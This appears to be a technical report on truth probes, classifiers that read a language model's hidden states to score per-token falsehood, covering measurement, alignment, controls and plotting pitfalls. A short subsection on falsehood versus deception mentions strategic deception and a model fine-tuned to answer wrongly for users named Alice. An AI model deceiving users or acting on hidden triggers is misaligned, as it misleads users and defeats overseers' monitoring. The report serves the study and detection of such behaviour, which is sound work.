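# Where in a response a truth probe's signal appears

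## What a truth probe reads at each token

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and scores how likely the text is to be false. The model computes a state for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, so a probe can score each token of an answer. These scores, in order, form a trace. Studies disagree about where in the trace an error appears. Some find a peak at the wrong word, others a gradual rise over the answer, and others a difference in scores before the answer begins. Much of this disagreement comes from how each group trained its probe and which texts it compared. In this report, a higher score means "more likely false", although some papers use the opposite sign.

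### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that update it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to the vector. An attention block gathers information from other positions in the text and adds the result. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds that result.

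The hidden state, h_t, is the vector for token t after a given layer. Its size depends on the model. Gaperon, the Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A ten-token answer from Gaperon therefore has 320 hidden states, and a probe typically reads the ten from one layer.

### The linear probe

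Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool for looking inside neural networks. Working with image classifiers, they took the vectors at each layer, fitted a separate linear classifier to predict the image's class, and left the network itself untouched. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. A truth probe applies the same idea to the hidden state at one token:

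s_t = w·h_t + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h_t, and b is a constant. To compute w·h_t, the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h_t lies along it.

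Researchers find w in more than one way. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) adjusted w and b until the probabilities matched human labels as closely as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also tried a simpler method on statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They averaged the hidden states of the true and false statements separately and used the difference between the two averages as w. This classified statements about as accurately as the fitted version.

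How well a probe works also depends on which layer it reads. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared layers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On natural-language benchmarks, the best results came from blocks 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and from blocks 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen. The Qwen blocks are later than the title's "mid-layer" suggests. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly improved the results.

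If a probe works, the hidden states hold the information in a form a linear classifier can detect, but the model may not use it. For example, Alain and Bengio found that on images of handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random, untrained weights reduced the probes' error rate from 8% to 2%.

### Causal attention and the one-position offset

In these models, an attention block at position t can read only from positions up to and including t, a restriction called causal attention. The hidden state h_t therefore depends only on the prompt and the answer up to and including token t. After the last layer, the model uses h_t to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these probabilities as p(x_{t+1} | x_{≤t}).

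Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "The capital is Sydney, on the coast." The hidden state at "is" produced the probabilities used to choose "Sydney". The hidden state at "Sydney" is computed only after that word is in the text, and it is used to predict the comma. So a high probe score at "Sydney" is measured after the word has been chosen. Anyone looking for a sign of the choice itself has to look one position earlier, at "is".

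The hidden state at "is", just before the model names Australia's capital, determines only the probabilities of the next token. Suppose it gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%, and the model samples at random. Two runs with the same text up to "is" have the same hidden state there and therefore the same probe score, even if one then answers correctly and the other doesn't. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) raises this objection against probes that read only the last token of the prompt, because such a probe gives every sampled answer to a question the same score, even when some are right and others wrong. The objection doesn't apply under greedy decoding, where the model always emits the most probable token and the prompt therefore determines the whole answer. The paper's own error-detection experiments use greedy decoding.

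### Three patterns on one wrong answer

The table gives invented probabilities of falsehood for the Sydney answer. The first column is the pre-generation position, which is the last token of the prompt. The hidden state at that position produces the first token of the answer.

| Pattern | end of prompt | The | capital | is | Sydney | , | on | the | coast | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
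| Local peak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Build-up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Early signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A local peak would suggest that the model registers the mismatch as it processes "Sydney", and that little of this carries over to the hidden states of later tokens. But the probe may simply be responding to the word itself. In the hidden states over the last word of a statement, Marks and Tegmark sometimes found clusters for statements ending in "China", whether true or false, and they switched to reading the hidden states over the full stop. The probe may also be responding to how improbable the word is. True statements are often more probable, but after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B ranks "France" above every other country, even though it makes the statement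 false. Across such negated statements, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was −0.63, so researchers can use them to test whether a probe tracks truth or probability.

If the signal builds up over the response, that would suggest that evidence of the error gathers as the model processes its own earlier words. When discussing their probes' limits, CH-Wang and colleagues say the signal might arise only after the wrong token, once the model has encoded what it wrote. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why training would produce such a signal in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, tracking whether the text so far is false makes later tokens easier to predict. They trained a one-layer toy model on data with that property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps,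 and much later its hidden states came to separate true from false statements linearly. They also report experiments on pretrained models that fit this account.

That mechanism better explains why scores might stay high after an error than why they would climb steadily. A late rise can also have a simpler cause, since Marks and Tegmark found that information about a whole clause collects at its closing punctuation. The jump at the full stop in the table's second row may therefore only reflect the end of the sentence.

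An early signal appears before any wrong word, so the probe cannot be responding to one. Orgad and colleagues interpret a signal right after the prompt as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. On that reading, a score of 0.8 means that the model tends to fail on questions like this, which would be a useful warning but not evidence about Sydney in particular. A more specific plan for the answer might also be present at that point, but a score at the end of the prompt cannot by itself show which of the two the probe is detecting. The early and late patterns can also occur together, with a trace that starts high, falls, and peaks again at the wrong word.

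### Score level and separability

A score of 0.8 at the end of the prompt (last row of the table) predicts an error only if the score there is lower for questions the model goes on to answer correctly, and one trace is not enough to establish that.

The height of a probe's score at one position in a response doesn't show how well scores at that position distinguish right responses from wrong ones. If a probe gives 0.7 at every comma, whatever the answer, its trace has a conspicuous bump there, but the score doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe always gives 0.15 at "is" before a wrong capital and 0.10 before a right one, the trace looks flat and low there, yet the score separates the two kinds of answer perfectly.

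The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case scores above a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Adding the same amount to all six scores doesn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. A plot of AUROC by position therefore doesn't show how high the scores are.

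Aiersilan reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes on held-out examples. But a probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. For example, a probe with an AUROC around 0.9 might, at some threshold, catch 80% of wrong tokens and wrongly flag 15% of the rest. If 20 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 147 false ones.

The shape of a trace can still help distinguish later outcomes. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* studied four reasoning models on safety and mathematics tasks and found that features such as a trace's trend and volatility made outcomes easier to tell apart. The finding comes from comparing many traces whose outcomes were known.

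### Who wrote the text

On-policy text is text that the probed model generated. Off-policy text comes from a person, another model or an experimenter's edit. Researchers can get the hidden states for either kind by feeding the finished text through the model token by token, a procedure called forced decoding.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on both the model's own errors and constructed ones. Llama-2-13B wrote news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions from source material in the prompt, and annotators marked what the source did not support. For the off-policy set, the researchers started from reference responses and created mismatches with the source. They scored detection by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. On the model's own restaurant descriptions, probes trained on such descriptions scored 0.90. Probes trained on the constructed errors scored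 0.71, the same as random guessing at a well-tuned rate. The drop was smaller for dialogue (0.94 to 0.83) and for news (0.75 to 0.66). In the other direction, a probe trained on the model's own summaries scored only 0.17 on edited ones, though transfer in that direction was good on the other two tasks.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports better results with artificial training text, with template-based examples working nearly as well as model-generated ones. The tasks are different enough that both results may be correct.

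Who wrote the response also limits where the signal can appear. If an experimenter types "Sydney" into an answer where the model would have produced "Canberra", the hidden state at the preceding word, "is", cannot hold a plan to say "Sydney". In a minimal pair, two texts that are identical up to one edited word, causal attention makes all the hidden states before the edit identical, so no probe can tell the texts apart there. If the edit is in the prompt, the hidden states can differ from the response's first token onward. CH-Wang and colleagues made this kind of edit in their dialogue and restaurant data, where they changed the source material and kept the response.

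### Whole-answer labels and token labels

A whole-answer label is a single true or false mark for a complete statement or response. It marks the Sydney answer as wrong without showing which word is wrong. Marks and Tegmark label each statement this way, and so does *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026). The PEP probe may read either a position before the answer exists or the second-last token after the model has processed the answer, and the label is the same in both cases.

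Token labels mark each token separately. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the smallest spans that would need changing, and counted a token as wrong if at least two of three annotators marked it. The annotators often disagreed about where a span began and ended. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes its labels from strong models such as GPT-5 and compares them with the detector's score at each token.

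The kind of label affects the trace. Token labels mark "Sydney" as wrong but not "coast", so training penalises a probe for scoring high on "coast", even if the hidden state there still carries much evidence of the earlier error. A narrow peak from such a probe is therefore partly a product of its training. Whole-answer labels don't create this penalty, but the result depends on which token the researchers read during training, or on how they pooled several tokens into one score. It is also unclear what the probe's score means at the other positions. Exact answer tokens, the tokens whose change would alter whether the answer is correct, may coincide with a labelled error, but correct answers have them too.

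### Falsehood and deception

A probe for falsehood does not by itself detect an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. The paper distinguishes this from being incorrect and from stating known falsehoods without deceptive intent. A model that has learned the wrong capital of a country, for example, is incorrect but not deceptive. A harder example from the paper is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. It may be producing a trained response without trying to influence what Alice believes.

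*Truthful AI* (2021) notes that a lie detector would test for a mismatch between a system's statements and its beliefs, so a system that believed its own false statements would pass. A truth probe trained on factual labels might catch that system if its hidden states carried some sign of the error, but the probe would have no falsehood to detect in an accurate statement meant to mislead.

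## How the location of the signal is measured and drawn

To find where an error's signal appears in an answer, researchers mark the wrong words and score every token with a probe. They then line up many answers and average the scores, because the scores for a single answer can peak anywhere by chance. Small choices in this process can move a peak by a token or two, and averaging each token's score with all the earlier ones can make a peak look like a slope.

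### From responses to token labels

The responses usually come from the model under study. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, sampled factual answers of up to 2,048 tokens from each model they probed. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, took responses from RAGTruth, a public collection with the errors already marked, and ran them through the models again to recover the output probabilities. They study uncertainty in those probabilities and don't train a probe, but their method of aligning tokens works just as well for probe scores.

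If the errors aren't marked yet, a person or another model has to mark them. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates, citations and similar items as supported or not. To test the labels, they planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their pipeline caught 729 of 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Reasoning text is harder to mark. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), three strong models each named the step at which a chain of reasoning went wrong. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases and agreed to within one step in 74%. A probe that misses the marked step by one may therefore be about as accurate as the marked location itself.

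A marked span is often longer than the error. In "born in 2002", an example from Obeso and colleagues, perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. The median marked span in one of their test sets was 5 tokens long, and the 90th percentile was 13. Long spans often name real people and institutions but state a false relation between them, so no single word is the error. A signal that peaks three tokens into such a span isn't necessarily late.

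The next step is to turn marked text into token labels. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* labels a token 1 if any of its characters overlap the marked text, and 0 otherwise. In "The capital is Sydney, on the coast.", the wrong word occupies characters 15 to 20, counting from 0. If the tokeniser splits it into "Syd" and "ney", both tokens get a 1. This rule works only if the marked text matches the response exactly, and the models that mark the text often misquote it. Only 64.25% of the fragments in that paper matched word for word, ranging from 26.57% for the weakest marking model to 95.66% for the best. After a second model repaired the quotations, 98.10% matched.

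*BALTO* (2026) describes another source of error. Researchers commonly find token positions by running the finished text through the tokeniser again, but the result can differ from the tokens the model generated. If the model generated "Syd" and "ney" and the tokeniser now produces one token, every later label is off by one. *BALTO* checks whether the two sequences match and, if they don't, decodes the original tokens piece by piece to rebuild the map between tokens and text.

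Similar errors occur in published work. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that in about half of their reasoning traces, the position they read for the final step was in an earlier step. They did not re-score their results with corrected positions.

### Aligning responses on the error

The probe reads the hidden state at each token, and the resulting score is assigned to that token. If a researcher instead assigns the score to the token generated from that state, a peak at "Sydney" appears one token late, on the comma that follows.

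Errors fall at different places in different responses, so the researcher renumbers the tokens relative to the first error. If the first wrong token is at position t_e, the token at position t gets the index k = t − t_e. The first wrong token is at k = 0, and the state that produced it is at k = −1. The aligned average A(k) is the mean score of the tokens at index k across all responses.

The set of responses that contribute to A(k) changes with k. Snel and Oh number tokens this way within each error span and focus on the first nine. The median span in their data is six to eight tokens long, depending on the model, so at most half of the spans have a ninth token. The first and ninth averages may therefore differ partly because long spans are a different sort of error from short ones. Computing both averages from only the spans that have a ninth token would remove this problem.

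A(k) also requires a comparison with correct text, but a correct response has no error to align on. For a question with a short answer, the natural comparison is the correct answer, so "Sydney" is compared with "Canberra". In longer text, Snel and Oh used tokens at corresponding positions in error-free responses, as well as tokens before the first error. They excluded the first generated token because its output probabilities look unusual whether or not it is wrong.

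Subhnil and colleagues used steps of at least 400 tokens. They defined the failing step as the one after which fresh continuations almost never reached the right answer. They compared this step with others at a similar relative depth in the same trace, within 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe still rated the trace as more likely wrong at the failing step. In a 4-billion-parameter model, with about a tenth as many traces to compare, they detected no difference.

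The last generated token is a poor place to measure the signal because, according to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), its hidden state often carries noise from repetition or off-topic text. The paper uses the hidden state at the last token of the first sentence instead.

### Measures of location

Take a ten-token answer whose eighth token is wrong, with raw scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Let I be the set of tokens labelled wrong, here only token 8, and let Î be the set of tokens that score above a chosen threshold. With bars for the number of tokens in a set,

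precision = |Î ∩ I| / |Î|

recall = |Î ∩ I| / |I|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 0.5, Î contains only token 8, and precision, recall and F1 all equal 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 on the same trace adds tokens 9 and 10 to Î. Recall stays at 1, but precision drops to 1/3 and F1 to 0.5.

Token AUROC needs no threshold. It compares every wrong token with every other token:

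token AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong token scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

In this example, the AUROC is 9/9, or 1. With many responses, the researcher can compute the AUROC within each response or pool all the tokens first, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose one ten-token response contains a single wrong token, and three other ten-token responses are entirely correct. A probe gives 0.8 to every token of the first response and 0.2 to every token of the others, so its scores don't show where in the first response the error is. Pooling gives 30 wins and 9 ties out of 39 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88, but the AUROC within the incorrect response is 0.5. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* limits the problem by pooling tokens from incorrect responses only, and Snel and Oh report both versions.

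Because wrong tokens are rare, the same detection paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when a detector raises many false alarms. If 2% of tokens are wrong, random guessing scores about 0.02 on this measure but 0.5 on AUROC.

The span maximum gives one number per marked span:

span score = the highest s_t among the tokens in the span

Obeso and colleagues score a span by the highest probability the probe gives any of its tokens, because this suits spans in which only one token is wrong. The maximum doesn't show where in the span the probe reacted, and it tends to be higher for longer spans. If each token had an independent 10% chance of a high score by chance alone, a 5-token span would contain at least one high score 41% of the time, and a 13-token span 75% of the time. In practice, neighbouring tokens' scores are correlated, so the gap is smaller, but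 wrong and right spans should still have similar lengths.

The most direct measure of location is the distance from peak to error:

d = (position of the highest score) − t_e

In the example, d is 0. A positive d means the peak comes late, and a negative d means it comes early. It's best to report the whole distribution of d rather than only the mean, since a peak five tokens early and one five tokens late average to zero.

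Subhnil and colleagues count a prediction as a hit if it falls within two steps of the failing step. They compare their probes with a rule that uses only the length of the trace and always predicts the same relative depth, which they fitted on other problems. Failing steps come late, at a median depth of 0.70 in the smaller model, so this rule is hard to beat, and a hit rate means little without a position-only baseline for comparison. In that model, a probe trained to find the failing step had an average hit rate of 0.463, against 0.469 for the length rule, and scored below the rule in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 0.026, but only under one of two training schemes. They suspect that noisy labels hide some of what the probes pick up.

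The last measure is the share of the total score inside the span:

share = (sum of scores in the span) / (sum of scores in the response)

The peak's share of the total score makes sense only if no score is negative, so researchers would normally compute it on probabilities. The example's scores are all positive and give a share of 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, compared with 0.1 for a flat trace. If the answer had 30 more tokens at 0.1 each, the share would fall to 0.16, even though the peak would be equally sharp.

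A probe can do well at judging whole responses but less well at marking the spans that contain errors. CH-Wang and colleagues compared their probes with an expert human annotator. Their probes beat the expert at deciding whether a response contained an error on all three tasks, by as much as 20 points of F1 on news summaries. The best probes matched or beat the expert at marking the spans in news summaries and restaurant descriptions but scored three points lower on dialogue.

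### Running means and false build-up

Some studies don't score each hidden state separately. They average the hidden states up to the current token and give the probe the average. For a linear probe, the effect of this is exact. Write h̄_n for the mean of the first n hidden states. Then

w·h̄_n + b = (w·h_1 + … + w·h_n)/n + b = (s_1 + … + s_n)/n

The raw score of the mean state equals the mean of the raw token scores, because we can multiply by w and average in either order, and the average of n copies of b is b.

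Averaging a probe's scores after the sigmoid gives a different result from averaging them before it. For example, raw scores of 0 and 4 become probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Averaging the raw scores first gives 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88.

The table shows the running mean for the example.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (wrong) | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
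| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Running mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.25 |

The token scores peak at token 8 and then fall. The running mean goes from 0.13 at token 7 to 0.225, 0.244 and 0.25, and its highest value is at the end. Each new score moves the mean m by a fraction of the difference between them:

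m_n = m_(n−1) + (s_n − m_(n−1))/n

The running mean keeps rising as long as new scores are above it, even if those scores are falling, so the bottom row alone looks like build-up. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) plots such running means for chains of arithmetic.

A reader who has the numbers behind a curve of raw running means can recover each token's score with s_n = n·m_n − (n−1)·m_(n−1). For token 10, that is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3. The size of the jump in the running mean also depends on where the error falls. A score of 0.9 at token 80, after a mean of 0.13, would raise the mean by only 0.01.

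### What a minimal pair cannot show

The two texts of a minimal pair have identical hidden states at every position before the edit. At the bottom of the model, each state is the vector for its token, and the tokens before the edit match. Each later layer computes the state at position t only from the previous layer's states at positions up to t, so the states before the edit also match at every later layer.

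Any probe's AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 before the edit. No early signal could have appeared in this design, so this result isn't evidence that models lack one. If a plot shows a gap before the edit, the cause is probably a wrong index or an edit that also changed earlier text.

A signal that appears before a wrong word can be tested only on text the model generated. If someone else supplied the word, the probe's scores before it may still differ between texts about hard and easy subjects, but they can't reflect the model's choice of that word.

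Sampled answers to the same question share every hidden state until their wording diverges. Within one question, an early signal can therefore appear only between that point and the error. A signal at the end of the prompt can come only from comparing different questions, so differences in difficulty could always explain it instead.

### Controls

Sampling several answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for the signal at later tokens. Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. A probe that detected only difficulty would score all 30 alike and do no better than chance. Their probe improved accuracy on every task, by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model was usually wrong or gave competing answers.

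For their short-answer test set, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers per trivia question and kept only questions for which all five were right or all five were wrong. This makes the labels clean, but no question has both a right and a wrong answer to compare. A probe could therefore score well on the set by recognising which questions the model tends to get wrong.

Consistency is a related confound. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared the average scores of several detection methods on correct and incorrect answers, then on answers that did and did not change with the form of the prompt. The scores followed consistency more closely than correctness. A model can be consistently wrong, so a detector that follows consistency would miss the model's most stable errors.

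Shuffled labels test for a different fault. If a researcher assigns the true and false labels to responses at random and retrains the probe, its AUROC on new responses should be about 0.5. A clearly higher figure means that information is leaking from the training set into the test set. Hewitt and Liang introduced a more structured version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word type a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

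selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task barely resembles language, because each word always has the same label and the best solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters. The objection is fair for grammar, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control still seems useful for truth probes, because researchers want to rule out a probe that has only memorised that "Sydney" is usually wrong.

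The control still seems useful for truth probes, since researchers want to rule out shortcuts such as memorising that "Sydney" is usually wrong.

Shifting the labels by one token tests the alignment. In the ten-token example, the AUROC is 1.0 with the label on token 8, 0.89 on token 9 and 0.22 on token 7, so the score is still high one token after the labeled token but not one token before it. If a shifted label gives a higher AUROC than the original across many responses, the token map is probably off by one, or the marks start too early or too late.

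Matching token types matters because errors tend to fall on names and numbers. Suppose ten of 100 tokens belong to names, and five of those ten are wrong. A probe that gives 1 to every name token and 0 to everything else has an AUROC of 0.97 when the wrong names are compared with all the other tokens, but 0.5 when they are compared with only the correct names. Wrong names should therefore be compared with correct names, wrong numbers with correct numbers, and full stops with other full stops. Obeso and colleagues come close to this by comparing fabricated entities with supported ones.

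Another way to check whether a probe is detecting token identity is to run it on layer 0, the vectors that enter the model before any layer has combined them. Goel and colleagues compared prompts with and without a planted arithmetic error. At the last token, layer 0 gave an AUROC of 0.5, as it must when the last tokens match. The layer 0 mean over the whole prompt gave about 0.91. This higher score must come from the tokens themselves. Goel and colleagues attribute it to later tokens that have already processed the error, but no such processing has happened at layer 0.

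Each response should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring hidden states share most of their context. If they are split between the two sets, the probe can recognise the response instead of detecting the error. Tokens from the same response also carry less information than the same number of independent tokens. If the scores of any two tokens in a response have a correlation of 0.1, 100 responses of 200 tokens estimate an average only as precisely as about 957 independent tokens, not 20,000. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole responses, or whole questions when each has several answers.

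The effect of the split varies. When Goel and colleagues held out all versions of a problem together, their AUROCs changed by at most 0.003. Subhnil and colleagues tried splitting by trace, which left 97.6% of the test traces sharing a problem with a training trace. The overall AUROC barely changed, but in the smaller model the gap between the probe's miss rates for two kinds of failure, after controls, rose from 0.037 to 0.085.

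They also trained a classifier on eleven features of the text alone, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks. It predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.81 for the hidden-state probe in both. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be visible in the text itself.

### Heatmaps, traces, grids and averages

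A heatmap colours each token of a response by its probe score. It's the easiest form to read because the reader sees the words, but it's also the easiest to distort. If the colours run from the lowest to the highest score within each response, the top token in a correct answer with scores between 0.05 and 0.10 looks as dark as the top token in a wrong answer that reaches 0.9. Using one fixed scale for all responses avoids this.

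Leaving low scores uncoloured creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a gradual build-up. Obeso and colleagues' entity heatmap hides scores below 0.4. With that cutoff, the ten-token example would show colour at tokens 8 and 9 but none before them, even if scores had climbed slowly from 0.1 to 0.39.

Hand-picked examples are even weaker evidence. Snel and Oh open with a heatmap of three responses, coloured by normalised uncertainty, in which the first wrong token stands out. Three responses are too few to support their claim, but they also report AUROCs over all 1,677 marked spans from that model, which do support it. If a paper shows individual responses, a random sample is more informative than a selection, and it should include correct answers and cases where the probe fails.

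A line trace plots score against token position and shows small changes that a heatmap loses, as long as the axis starts at a sensible value and the caption labels the line as a raw score, a probability or a running mean. Smoothing has a similar effect to a running mean, but over fewer tokens. A centred three-token average of the example gives token 7 a value of 0.4, which looks like a warning one token before the error but appears only because the average includes the 0.9 at token 8.

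A layer-by-position grid, which Orgad and colleagues use, has layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell usually holds the AUROC of a separate probe, so a dark cell means that the probe separates true from false responses well, not that the probe gave a high score. A grid of 32 layers and ten positions contains 320 results, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the cell on one set of responses and report its AUROC on another.

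Error-aligned averages are the best of these forms for comparing a local peak with build-up, because they use every response and line up the errors. Averages aligned on the start of the response can show a gradual rise that no single response has. Suppose four traces jump from 0.1 to 0.9 at tokens 3, 5, 7 and 9 and stay there. Their average rises from 0.1 through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.9. If the traces are aligned on the jump instead, the average goes straight from 0.1 to 0.9.

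Aligning traces on the error depends on marking its position accurately. If three traces each have one peak of 0.9 over a background of 0.1, but the marks put the peaks at k = −1, 0 and 1, the average is a low hump of 0.37 across three tokens. The part of the hump before the marked error could be mistaken for an early signal. Plotting a sample of individual traces behind the average, with the number of responses at each k, lets readers check for both effects.

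## Separate probes trained at each position

A position sweep trains a new probe at each token position and compares how well the probes tell right answers from wrong ones. In these sweeps, errors are often predictable before the model has written anything, and usually more predictable at the words that give the answer. Predictability before the response begins is harder to interpret, because a probe at the end of the prompt may only be detecting questions that the model tends to get wrong.

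### What a sweep measures

The probe at each position has its own weights and constant, so ten positions give ten directions. Researchers often choose the best layer separately for each position too. The AUROC at a position therefore measures how well a linear probe can decode truth there. It doesn't show how any one probe's score changes over the response.

Suppose each hidden state has only two entries. At the end of the question, the state is (1, 0) before a wrong answer and (−1, 0) before a right one. At the answer token, it is (0, 1) for a wrong answer and (0, −1) for a right one. A sweep gives an AUROC of 1.0 at both positions. But the first probe uses only the first entry, which is 0 in every state at the answer token, so it gives all those states the same score and its AUROC there is 0.5. A trace from the first probe would therefore show the signal vanishing, even though the sweep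 shows it unchanged.

A researcher can check whether two positions share a direction by training a probe at one and testing it at the other. Comparing the raw scores of separately trained probes doesn't show this, because each probe has its own scale.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same position in different responses. The fourth word is the answer in "The capital is Sydney", but it comes after the answer in "Sydney, on the coast". Counting from the start of the response therefore groups answer words with words that come after the answer. Choosing positions by their role, such as "last token of the answer", avoids this but requires a way to find the answer in each response.

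### Exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues chose probe positions by their role in the text: the end of the question, the last two generated tokens, and the exact answer tokens ("Sydney" in the earlier example). They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, film casts, arithmetic, film reviews and pronoun puzzles. On nearly all of the datasets, the models answered freely instead of following a short-answer format.

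The researchers used simple rules to find the exact answer tokens when a task had a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7b-instruct to copy out the short answer and checked that the copied text occurred in the response. They dropped a question after five failed attempts. In a separate test on 1,000 trivia questions, the models extracted answers from their own outputs with success rates of 95% to 99%.

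For open questions, this procedure finds right answers with a text search and wrong answers with a model. If the model tended to copy longer spans than the search, the last answer token would fall in a different place in the two groups, and a probe could use that difference. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the exact answer also has a clear advantage on Winobias, where the answer is one of two professions and simple rules can find it whether it is right or wrong.

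Across layers and positions, the researchers found a strong signal right after the prompt, a dip as the response began, a peak at the exact answer, and a smaller rise towards the end. The table gives their AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models, using the last token of the exact answer.

| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
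|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

On trivia, the probe trained at Mistral's last token scores 14 points of AUROC lower than the one trained at its exact answer, and lower even than the one trained at the end of the question. For Llama, the gap between the answer and the last token is only 2 points. The base version of Llama falls in between, with an AUROC of 0.73 at the end of the question, 0.82 at the exact answer and 0.77 at the last token. On arithmetic, both Mistral and Llama show a large peak at the answer.

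The peak is also wider than one token. Probes trained on the token just after the answer did about as well as those trained on the last answer token (0.86 against 0.85 for Mistral on trivia), while probes trained on the first answer token or the token before that did worse. Causal attention would produce this pattern if the signal depends on which answer the model gave, because the last answer token is the first position where the hidden state can reflect the whole answer, and later positions can still attend to it.

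The pattern has exceptions. On Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the end-of-question probe was at chance for both base models (0.51 and 0.48). On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the end-of-question probe for base Mistral had a higher AUROC (0.88) than the exact-answer probe (0.84).

The signal can peak at the answer in many datasets even if the probes found a different direction in each. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it hadn't been trained on, most results were above chance, but the model's output scores for the answer tokens usually performed just as well. The probes transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

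### The first five positions

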